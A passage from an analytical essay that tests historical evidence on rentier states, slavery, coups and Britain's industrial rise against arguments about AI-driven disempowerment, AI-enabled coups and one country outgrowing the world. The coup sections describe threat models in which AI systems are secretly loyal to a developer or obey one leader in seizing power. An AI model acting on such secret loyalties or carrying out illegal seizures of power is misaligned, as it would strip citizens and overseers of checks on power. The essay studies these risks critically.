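Andersen and Ross note that oil keeps autocracies from becoming democratic but on average has no effect on existing democracies. This is a reason to worry that AI revenue would make a dictator harder to remove, but a much weaker reason to expect it to turn an established democracy into a dictatorship.

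Norway is the best-known example of a democracy that found oil and stayed democratic. It already had a long democratic tradition and an effective civil service. According to VoxEU's *Norway's wealth not just oil*, the government has taken about 80% of the resource rent, roughly the profit left after production costs, but has saved most of it. So good institutions can survive a large outside income, and a government can choose not to rely on it. But Norway still needs its people to run its businesses, hospitals and army, and Kulveit and colleagues are worried about a future in which it wouldn't need them.

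### Slavery and serfdom

The hardest cases for the dependence argument are those where rulers and landowners badly needed labour and took it by force. Planters in the American South depended on enslaved people for their wealth and gave them no rights. Russian landlords depended on serfs, and the tsars conscripted serfs into one of the largest armies in Europe without giving them a say in government.

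Labour shortages could even make coercion worse. After the Black Death made workers scarce across Europe in the fourteenth century, serfdom declined in much of western Europe, but landlords in much of eastern Europe tightened it over the following centuries. Being needed gave workers bargaining power only where they could withhold their work, by moving away, organizing or fighting back.

Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that past societies committed atrocities, but they think reliance on people limited how bad things could get, because a system that failed to meet basic human needs would eventually collapse. That limit could be very loose. Caribbean sugar planters depended on enslaved workers, but they could replace those who died by buying more people from slave traders, and on many plantations deaths outnumbered births.

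This history makes AI look more dangerous in one respect, since it could become a cheap replacement for almost everyone. It also weakens the paper's explanation of why people in many countries now live well. If dependence alone could lead to slavery, laws, unions and moral beliefs must be much of the reason people live well, and some of these might still protect people after employers stopped needing them.

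### Using history to predict something new

Kulveit and colleagues argue that history shows institutions serving people because they depend on them. They also write that this influence is hard to notice "because we have never seen its absence", and that AI is unlike previous technologies because it could replace people in nearly every role. These claims are in some tension, but they can all be true. Past cases could show that states serve people less when they need them less, and evidence about AI could show that the need is about to disappear. However, nobody has observed a state with no need for people, so the forecast extends a pattern from ordinary states and oil states to a far more extreme case.

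If the American labour share stayed near 60% through the arrival of electricity and computers, someone who simply counted past technologies would predict that it will survive AI too. Kulveit and colleagues therefore have to argue that AI is different, using evidence about what AI can do. They also have to accept that if past recoveries from disruption are a poor guide because earlier technologies still needed people, past harms are a poor guide for the same reason. States also came to need people less when armies shrank after 1970, but democracy continued to spread.

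### Whether people would resist

Kulveit and colleagues anticipate the objection that people would notice what was happening and stop it. They answer that pressure in one part of society spreads to the others. Voters might try to protect jobs through the state, for example, but companies that profit from AI could use their growing wealth to change policy and public opinion.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) calls this kind of scenario technologically determinist. Jedlička argues that Kulveit and colleagues extend current trends, treat people as onlookers, and include only feedback that makes the danger worse. In a real society, harm from AI could also provoke strikes, new laws or revolts that slow its spread. Jedlička uses "social singularity" for a point at which the mere expectation of very advanced AI produces a reaction strong enough to redirect its development.

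Jedlička's main examples of resistance are the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing Riots of the early 1830s, in which people destroyed threshing machines. Marxism is an example of how a theory about industrial society can inspire movements that change it. The printing press helped spread the ideas of the Reformation, but only in combination with political conditions it did not create. Railways show how much can depend on a single decision or event. An act of Parliament in 1846 settled a fight over the width of British tracks, and the Union's victory in the American Civil War helped one width replace more than twenty others in the United States. Jedlička therefore expects AI to take different paths in different countries, rather than lead to the same disempowerment everywhere.

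Jedlička calls these analogies "mainly heuristic" and concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. He also warns against survivorship bias, since societies that escaped earlier technological traps might not escape this one. And he accepts that gradual disempowerment could continue for a long time before unrest interrupted it.

The charge of determinism is only partly fair. Kulveit and colleagues say intervention is still possible, and propose limits on AI ownership, taxes on AI revenue and stronger democratic processes. They also discuss whether the state, the economy and culture could keep one another in check, but mostly explain how this could fail. Jedlička is right that they say little about organized conflict. They suggest that a state with advanced AI might predict and shut down unrest, but they don't examine what people might do before a state had that ability.

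The authors do not appear to have replied to Jedlička. In an earlier post, *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, Kulveit described ways that thoughtful people avoid the core argument. These patterns may explain some reactions, but they don't answer a specific objection about resistance. A LessWrong reader made the related criticism that people have long been losing power to bureaucracies and corporations. The reply was that those organizations have always had to keep some people happy and healthy enough to run them, and that AI would remove this constraint.

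Jedlička's examples follow the same reasoning. The Luddites were skilled workers facing replacement by machines, and they lost. Later labour movements won much more, partly because employers couldn't run their factories during a strike. Jedlička also points to the Writers Guild of America, which demanded rules on AI in 2023, when film and television studios still needed writers. Such resistance has a much better chance if it comes early, while people can still withhold something that companies and governments need.

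## The arguments from past coups and from Britain's industrial lead

Soldiers and officials can refuse orders as well as withhold their labour. Forethought researchers Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that even dictators have relied on other people to fight and govern for them, and that those people's reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders has been a crucial check on power. They build a theory on this claim, the military half of which Dafoe made in a single sentence. They define an AI-enabled coup as a seizure of power by a person or small group that relies on advanced AI in place of human supporters, and they think one could happen even in an established democracy.

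They see three main sources of danger. AI systems that replace soldiers or civil servants might openly obey one leader. Developers might build AI systems that are secretly loyal to someone. And a few executives or officials might have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, weapons research or hacking. All three cases involve AI that surpasses the best human experts in those fields. In the first two, governments or armies have also already adopted it.

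### Who has to cooperate in a coup

More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010. Coups have since become less common, while researchers have grown more worried about democratic backsliding, in which an elected leader gradually removes the checks on their own power. Davidson discussed further cases in a podcast interview with Filan, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. These are the main cases from the report and the interview.

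| Case | What it is meant to show |
|---|---|
| Gabon (150 soldiers), Dahomey in 1967 (60) and Ghana in 1981 (10) | A tiny part of an army can bring down a government |
| A military government in Ghana that gave up power | Rulers who seize power still need the rest of society to cooperate |
| Venezuela | An elected leader can slowly turn a long-standing democracy into an autocracy |
| Hungary and Poland | Backsliding can happen in relatively mature democracies |
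| The "Saturday Night Massacre" in the United States | Officials can refuse orders they consider wrong |
| American fruit companies in "banana republics" | Private companies have occasionally arranged coups |

The cases in the first row seem to contradict the premise that seizing power requires many people's cooperation, since they suggest that ten soldiers can overthrow a government. Davidson answers with an argument from *Seizing Power*, by the political scientist Naunihal Singh. Singh argues that soldiers dread fighting one another and want to be on the winning side, so each acts on what he expects the others to do. A small faction can therefore win if the rest of the army believes that it has already won. The plotters need only a few active helpers, but they also need a great many people not to intervene.

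On this account, a soldier's response to a coup depends less on his conscience than on his beliefs about other soldiers. Davidson thinks an American president would struggle to get the army's help in a coup because soldiers are loyal to the Constitution and expect their colleagues to be loyal too. In another country, soldiers might accept a coup they all disliked because none of them knew how the others felt.

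The three small coups are also weaker evidence than they look. All took place in young states with small armies, so we can't infer much from the ten or 150 soldiers used there about how many it would take in a large, rich democracy. Davidson and colleagues date the Gabon coup to 1963 and count it as a success, but it took place in February 1964, and French troops restored President Léon M'Ba within days. The plotters had dealt with Gabon's own army but not with an outside power willing to fight.

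### How often refusal has worked

It is hard to say how often refusal has stopped a coup. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne, whose count of successful coups the report uses, found that about half of the attempts since 1950 failed, but some of those may have failed because someone discovered the plot or because loyal troops outnumbered the plotters. Davidson and colleagues cite Singh for the claim that soldiers often refuse to help, but don't give a rate.

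Refusal to obey orders can decide whether a coup succeeds. In Germany in 1920, Wolfgang Kapp's supporters took Berlin with little resistance from the army, but civil servants would not carry out his orders, workers went on a general strike, and his government collapsed within a week. In Algiers in 1961, many French conscripts refused to follow the generals who had seized the city. In Moscow in 1991, elite units did not carry out the expected assault on the Russian parliament building. In Chile in 1973, by contrast, the armed forces acted together, and the officers who objected could not stop them.

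The Saturday Night Massacre is a more ambiguous example than the report suggests. In October 1973, President Nixon ordered the attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general and his deputy both resigned rather than do it, and the next official in line then dismissed the prosecutor. The resignations failed to block the order, but they caused a public outcry that helped to end Nixon's presidency.

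Refusing to go along with a coup doesn't always protect democracy either. When opponents of Hugo Chávez, Venezuela's elected president, detained him in April 2002, soldiers and crowds who rejected the new government brought him back within two days. Chávez then kept weakening the checks on his power. This kind of backsliding depends more on voters, legislators and judges than on soldiers, and those groups may cooperate for years because each step looks legal or popular. Ordinary elections can also reverse it, as when Poland's governing party lost its majority in 2023.

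### What AI would change

These cases suggest that AI would affect seizing power differently from holding it. Kapp took the capital but couldn't run the country. A ruler who hadn't won people over would need AI that could replace civil servants and much of the workforce to avoid the same failure, which is close to the full automation that both Garfinkel and Kulveit et al. discuss. Seizing power might require much less. Davidson told Filan that a tenth of an automated army could be enough if it were loyal to the plotters and the rest did nothing during a constitutional crisis. Singh's theory makes that plausible, since most soldiers in past coups also did nothing.

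We can't tell from past coups whether AI soldiers would obey. Davidson and colleagues recommend training AI systems to follow the law, buying military AI from more than one supplier, and dividing control of it among several people. An AI system that reliably refused illegal orders could be a stronger check than human soldiers, because it wouldn't wait to see who was winning. The researchers worry that leaders will demand obedience instead, especially in a crisis. An American president could argue that the commander-in-chief is entitled to it, and Davidson is not confident that the Constitution's text rules this out.

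It is also hard to tell why coups are rare in mature democracies. Davidson and colleagues attribute this to soldiers' loyalty. But mature democracies also tend to be rich, and Boix found that rich democracies almost never break down. If wealth deters coups in some other way, such as by giving more people a stake in the existing order, automating the army would remove less of the protection against coups than Davidson and colleagues imply.

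There is little precedent for a coup by an AI company. Davidson calls the fruit companies' coups rare, and they took place in poor countries where a foreign firm had enormous influence. He knew of no arms manufacturer that had used its own weapons to take over a state. He suggested that this is partly because the weapons have needed soldiers to operate them, and partly because armies buy from several companies, which would all have to collude. Filan raised the case of Yevgeny Prigozhin. Prigozhin commanded his own mercenaries, as the owner of a robot army might command its robots, but their march towards Moscow in 2023 failed when he called it off.

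The report also borrows the rentier state argument and mentions Britain, whose industrial lead helped it conquer territory around the world. Thousands of firms and the people who ran their machines shared that power. Davidson and colleagues fear that a few people could control an AI-run industrial base of comparable importance. Davidson examined the economic side of the British comparison in more detail four months later.

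### Outgrowing the rest of the world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson asks whether a country could gain such an advantage through economic growth alone.

Recent economic growth has been roughly exponential. If two countries both grow at 3% a year, the larger one stays larger by the same proportion. Davidson thinks that if AI could do all cognitive and physical work, growth would become superexponential, meaning that the growth rate itself would rise. A country could spend its output on more AI and robots, which would produce more output to spend on still more of them. He acknowledges that most economists do not expect a large acceleration.

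His illustration uses the equation Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is time and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is then k times current output, so a country with eight times the output grows eight times as fast. A footnote gives a simpler version, in which one country's output is 50% larger than another's. At 3% growth, that puts it about 14 years ahead. If both countries follow the same growth path, the leader stays 14 years ahead. But once output doubles every two years, 14 years is seven doublings, so the leader's output is 128 times as large as the other country's.

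Trade complicates this, because if the United States produced a quarter of world output and the other countries traded freely with one another, they would together form the larger economy and outgrow it. A country therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest of the world on its own. Davidson uses Britain's example to argue that the United States might reach that share.

### The British figures

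According to Forethought, Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. Because a 25% share can't rise eightfold, Davidson multiplies American output relative to everyone else's. If world output is 1, the United States produces 0.25 and other countries produce 0.75. Multiplying the American figure by eight gives 2, and 2 / (2 + 0.75) is about 73%. The same calculation for China, starting from a 20% share, gives two thirds.

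The eightfold rise depends heavily on the dates. Davidson's footnote gives Britain 1% of world output in 1500 and 8% in 1900. That period begins more than two centuries before the Industrial Revolution, which the political scientist Jeffrey Ding dated to 1760–1840 in an interview with The Wire China. The economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates, in the table *World GDP, 20 Countries and Regional Totals, 0–1998 A.D*, allow the same calculation from later starting points. They put Britain's share in 1870 at 9.1%.

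| Starting year | British share of world output | Growth relative to everyone else by 1870 | American share after the same relative growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1500 | 1.1% | 8.7 times | 74% |
| 1700 | 2.9% | 3.4 times | 53% |
| 1820 | 5.2% | 1.8 times | 38% |

If the period starts in 1700, the United States is barely above the 50% threshold, and the period is still more than twice as long as the one Ding gives. If it starts in 1820, the United States is well below the threshold. The early figures are also rough. Broadberry notes in *The Industrial Revolution and the Great Divergence* that Maddison's dataset contained a large amount of "guesstimation" for the years before 1870, which include all three starting points.

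Maddison's later figures weaken the analogy further. In 1870 Britain's economy was slightly larger than America's. By 1913 America's was more than twice the size of Britain's, Germany's was also larger, and Britain's share of world output had fallen to 8.3%. Britain, the first country to industrialize, never came close to producing half of the world's output. AI might cause a much larger shift than steam and iron did, but that claim needs evidence other than Britain's history.

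A group of countries would not need such a rise. Davidson's figures for the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia add up to just over 50% of world output today, though the group would fall below half if Australia left.

### Whether the leader could keep its lead

Even a country with most of the world's output would depend on others for some goods, such as advanced computer chips, which no country can make alone. Davidson replies that a leading country might accept a temporary loss of output, or decouple gradually, if it expected to dominate soon afterwards. Members of a winning group might also worry that some of them would later exclude the rest in the same way. He thinks a shared ideology could hold such a group together, and that a national government could prevent its own country from splitting.

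Davidson is most convinced by the objection that other countries could copy the leader's technology. Japan and China grew quickly in the twentieth century partly by adopting what others had invented. American AI companies would also want to sell to foreign factories, because AI is more valuable when combined with machines and workers, and most of those are outside the United States. Many of the new robots might therefore be built abroad. Stopping this would take a large, coordinated effort against the wishes of American businesses. He thinks a group that had seized power in a coup, as in his earlier argument, might make such an effort.

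Some readers thought Davidson was too optimistic about lagging countries. One pointed out that most of the world's labour and raw materials were outside Europe in 1500 as well, yet Europeans captured much of the gain from the trade that followed. Europeans later built mines and railways in Africa and India without giving those places control of the profits. Davidson called the comparison chilling but replied that governments today could tax factories on their own soil. Colonial powers often used force to prevent that, so the comparison is better evidence for the danger of conquest than for the idea that one country could peacefully outgrow the rest.

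The same reader argued that if AI made one country's research a hundred times faster, engineers elsewhere would still copy its products at human speed. Davidson answered that those engineers would have capable AI to help them. Much therefore depends on whether countries a few months behind can still build or buy AI nearly as good as the leader's.

Another critic objected that economic size no longer guarantees dominance. The American economy is about 15 times as large as Russia's and 1,000 times as large as North Korea's, but nuclear weapons keep the United States from imposing its will on either. Davidson had deliberately left military questions out of his essay, and he accepted that this was an oversight. He suggested that a large enough technological lead might eventually overcome nuclear deterrence. No country has ever neutralized a nuclear power's arsenal in this way, so there is little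 historical evidence for judging whether it could happen.

### Leadership through widespread use

*The Rise and Fall of Great Technologies and Powers* (Ding, 2021) argues that a country's power depends more on how widely its economy adopts general purpose technologies than on whether it dominates innovation in a few fast-growing industries. Many scholars believe that a country rises by dominating such industries, for example cotton textiles in Britain, and collecting the profits before others catch up. Ding tests the two explanations on three cases.

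Ding attributes Britain's rise in the first industrial revolution mainly to the spread of iron machinery across many industries, helped by a large pool of skilled mechanics, rather than to its early lead in cotton. In the second industrial revolution, the United States overtook Britain by spreading methods for making interchangeable parts and training many mechanical engineers to use them. In the third case, Japan came to dominate the production of important electronics, but American businesses made wider use of computers, and Japan's productivity stopped catching up with America's in the 1990s.

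All three shifts took decades. If AI follows the same pattern, the country with the best laboratory may not gain the most from it, and its rivals will have time to respond. This doesn't rule out a very large lead, since a country could be far better than others at putting AI to use. But Ding studied only three cases, and in each one people had to learn to use the technology. AI that could install itself and redesign a factory might spread much faster.

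Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, also expect adoption to take decades. In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", they distinguish progress in what AI can do from the slower work of fitting it into organizations. Factories, for example, gained little from electric motors until owners rearranged production around the motors.

CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* reports Microsoft's claim that AI has spread faster than any earlier general purpose technology. Microsoft estimated in November 2025 that 26.3% of working-age people in the United States used AI, compared with 15.4% in China, although China had about 2.6 times as many users. Microsoft sells AI, so it has an interest in reporting fast adoption. Its user counts also don't measure how many firms have reorganized their work, which Narayanan and Kapoor expect to happen slowly.

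Their objection applies less inside AI companies. Davidson and colleagues point out that executives can automate their own research without waiting for customers or regulators. They cite Davidson's estimate of a 40% chance that, once AI research is fully automated, better software alone would produce three years' worth of progress in four months. At that pace, a company a few months ahead would have an enormous lead. Two trends work against such a lead. The computing power needed to match a given AI system has been falling about threefold each year, and more than twenty groups have trained expensive models since 2020, up from four in the two decades before.

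Davidson considers it unlikely but plausible that one company could outgrow the rest of the world. In his example, the company buys $1 trillion of physical capital and has nine months before rivals catch up. Its factories and robots would have to double in number every month to overtake the $400 trillion owned by everyone else. He expects doubling to take about a year at first, though he later decided that very advanced AI might shorten this considerably.

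Some people support forecasts of runaway growth with very long records of world output, which appear to show growth speeding up steadily as the economy expands. In a 2020 essay, Garfinkel argued that the figures for early periods are too unreliable to show a smooth acceleration, and that they fit about equally well with a few separate jumps, such as the Industrial Revolution. This objection does not refute Davidson's argument, which relies on a theory of what happens when output can buy more labour. But if Garfinkel is right, the historical record offers little support for that theory.

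### How concentrated power is now

Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, also wrote the 80,000 Hours profile of extreme power concentration, updated in December 2025. By Hadshar's figures, almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections, and the three richest men are together worth more than $1 trillion. But no country earns more than about a quarter of world output, and no company earns as much as 1%.

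By those figures, power could become much more concentrated. Hadshar's reasons for expecting this are mostly about AI and largely match those in *AI-Enabled Coups*. She describes automation on the scale she has in mind as historically unprecedented, so her case depends much more on forecasts of AI's capabilities than on earlier coups or industrial revolutions.
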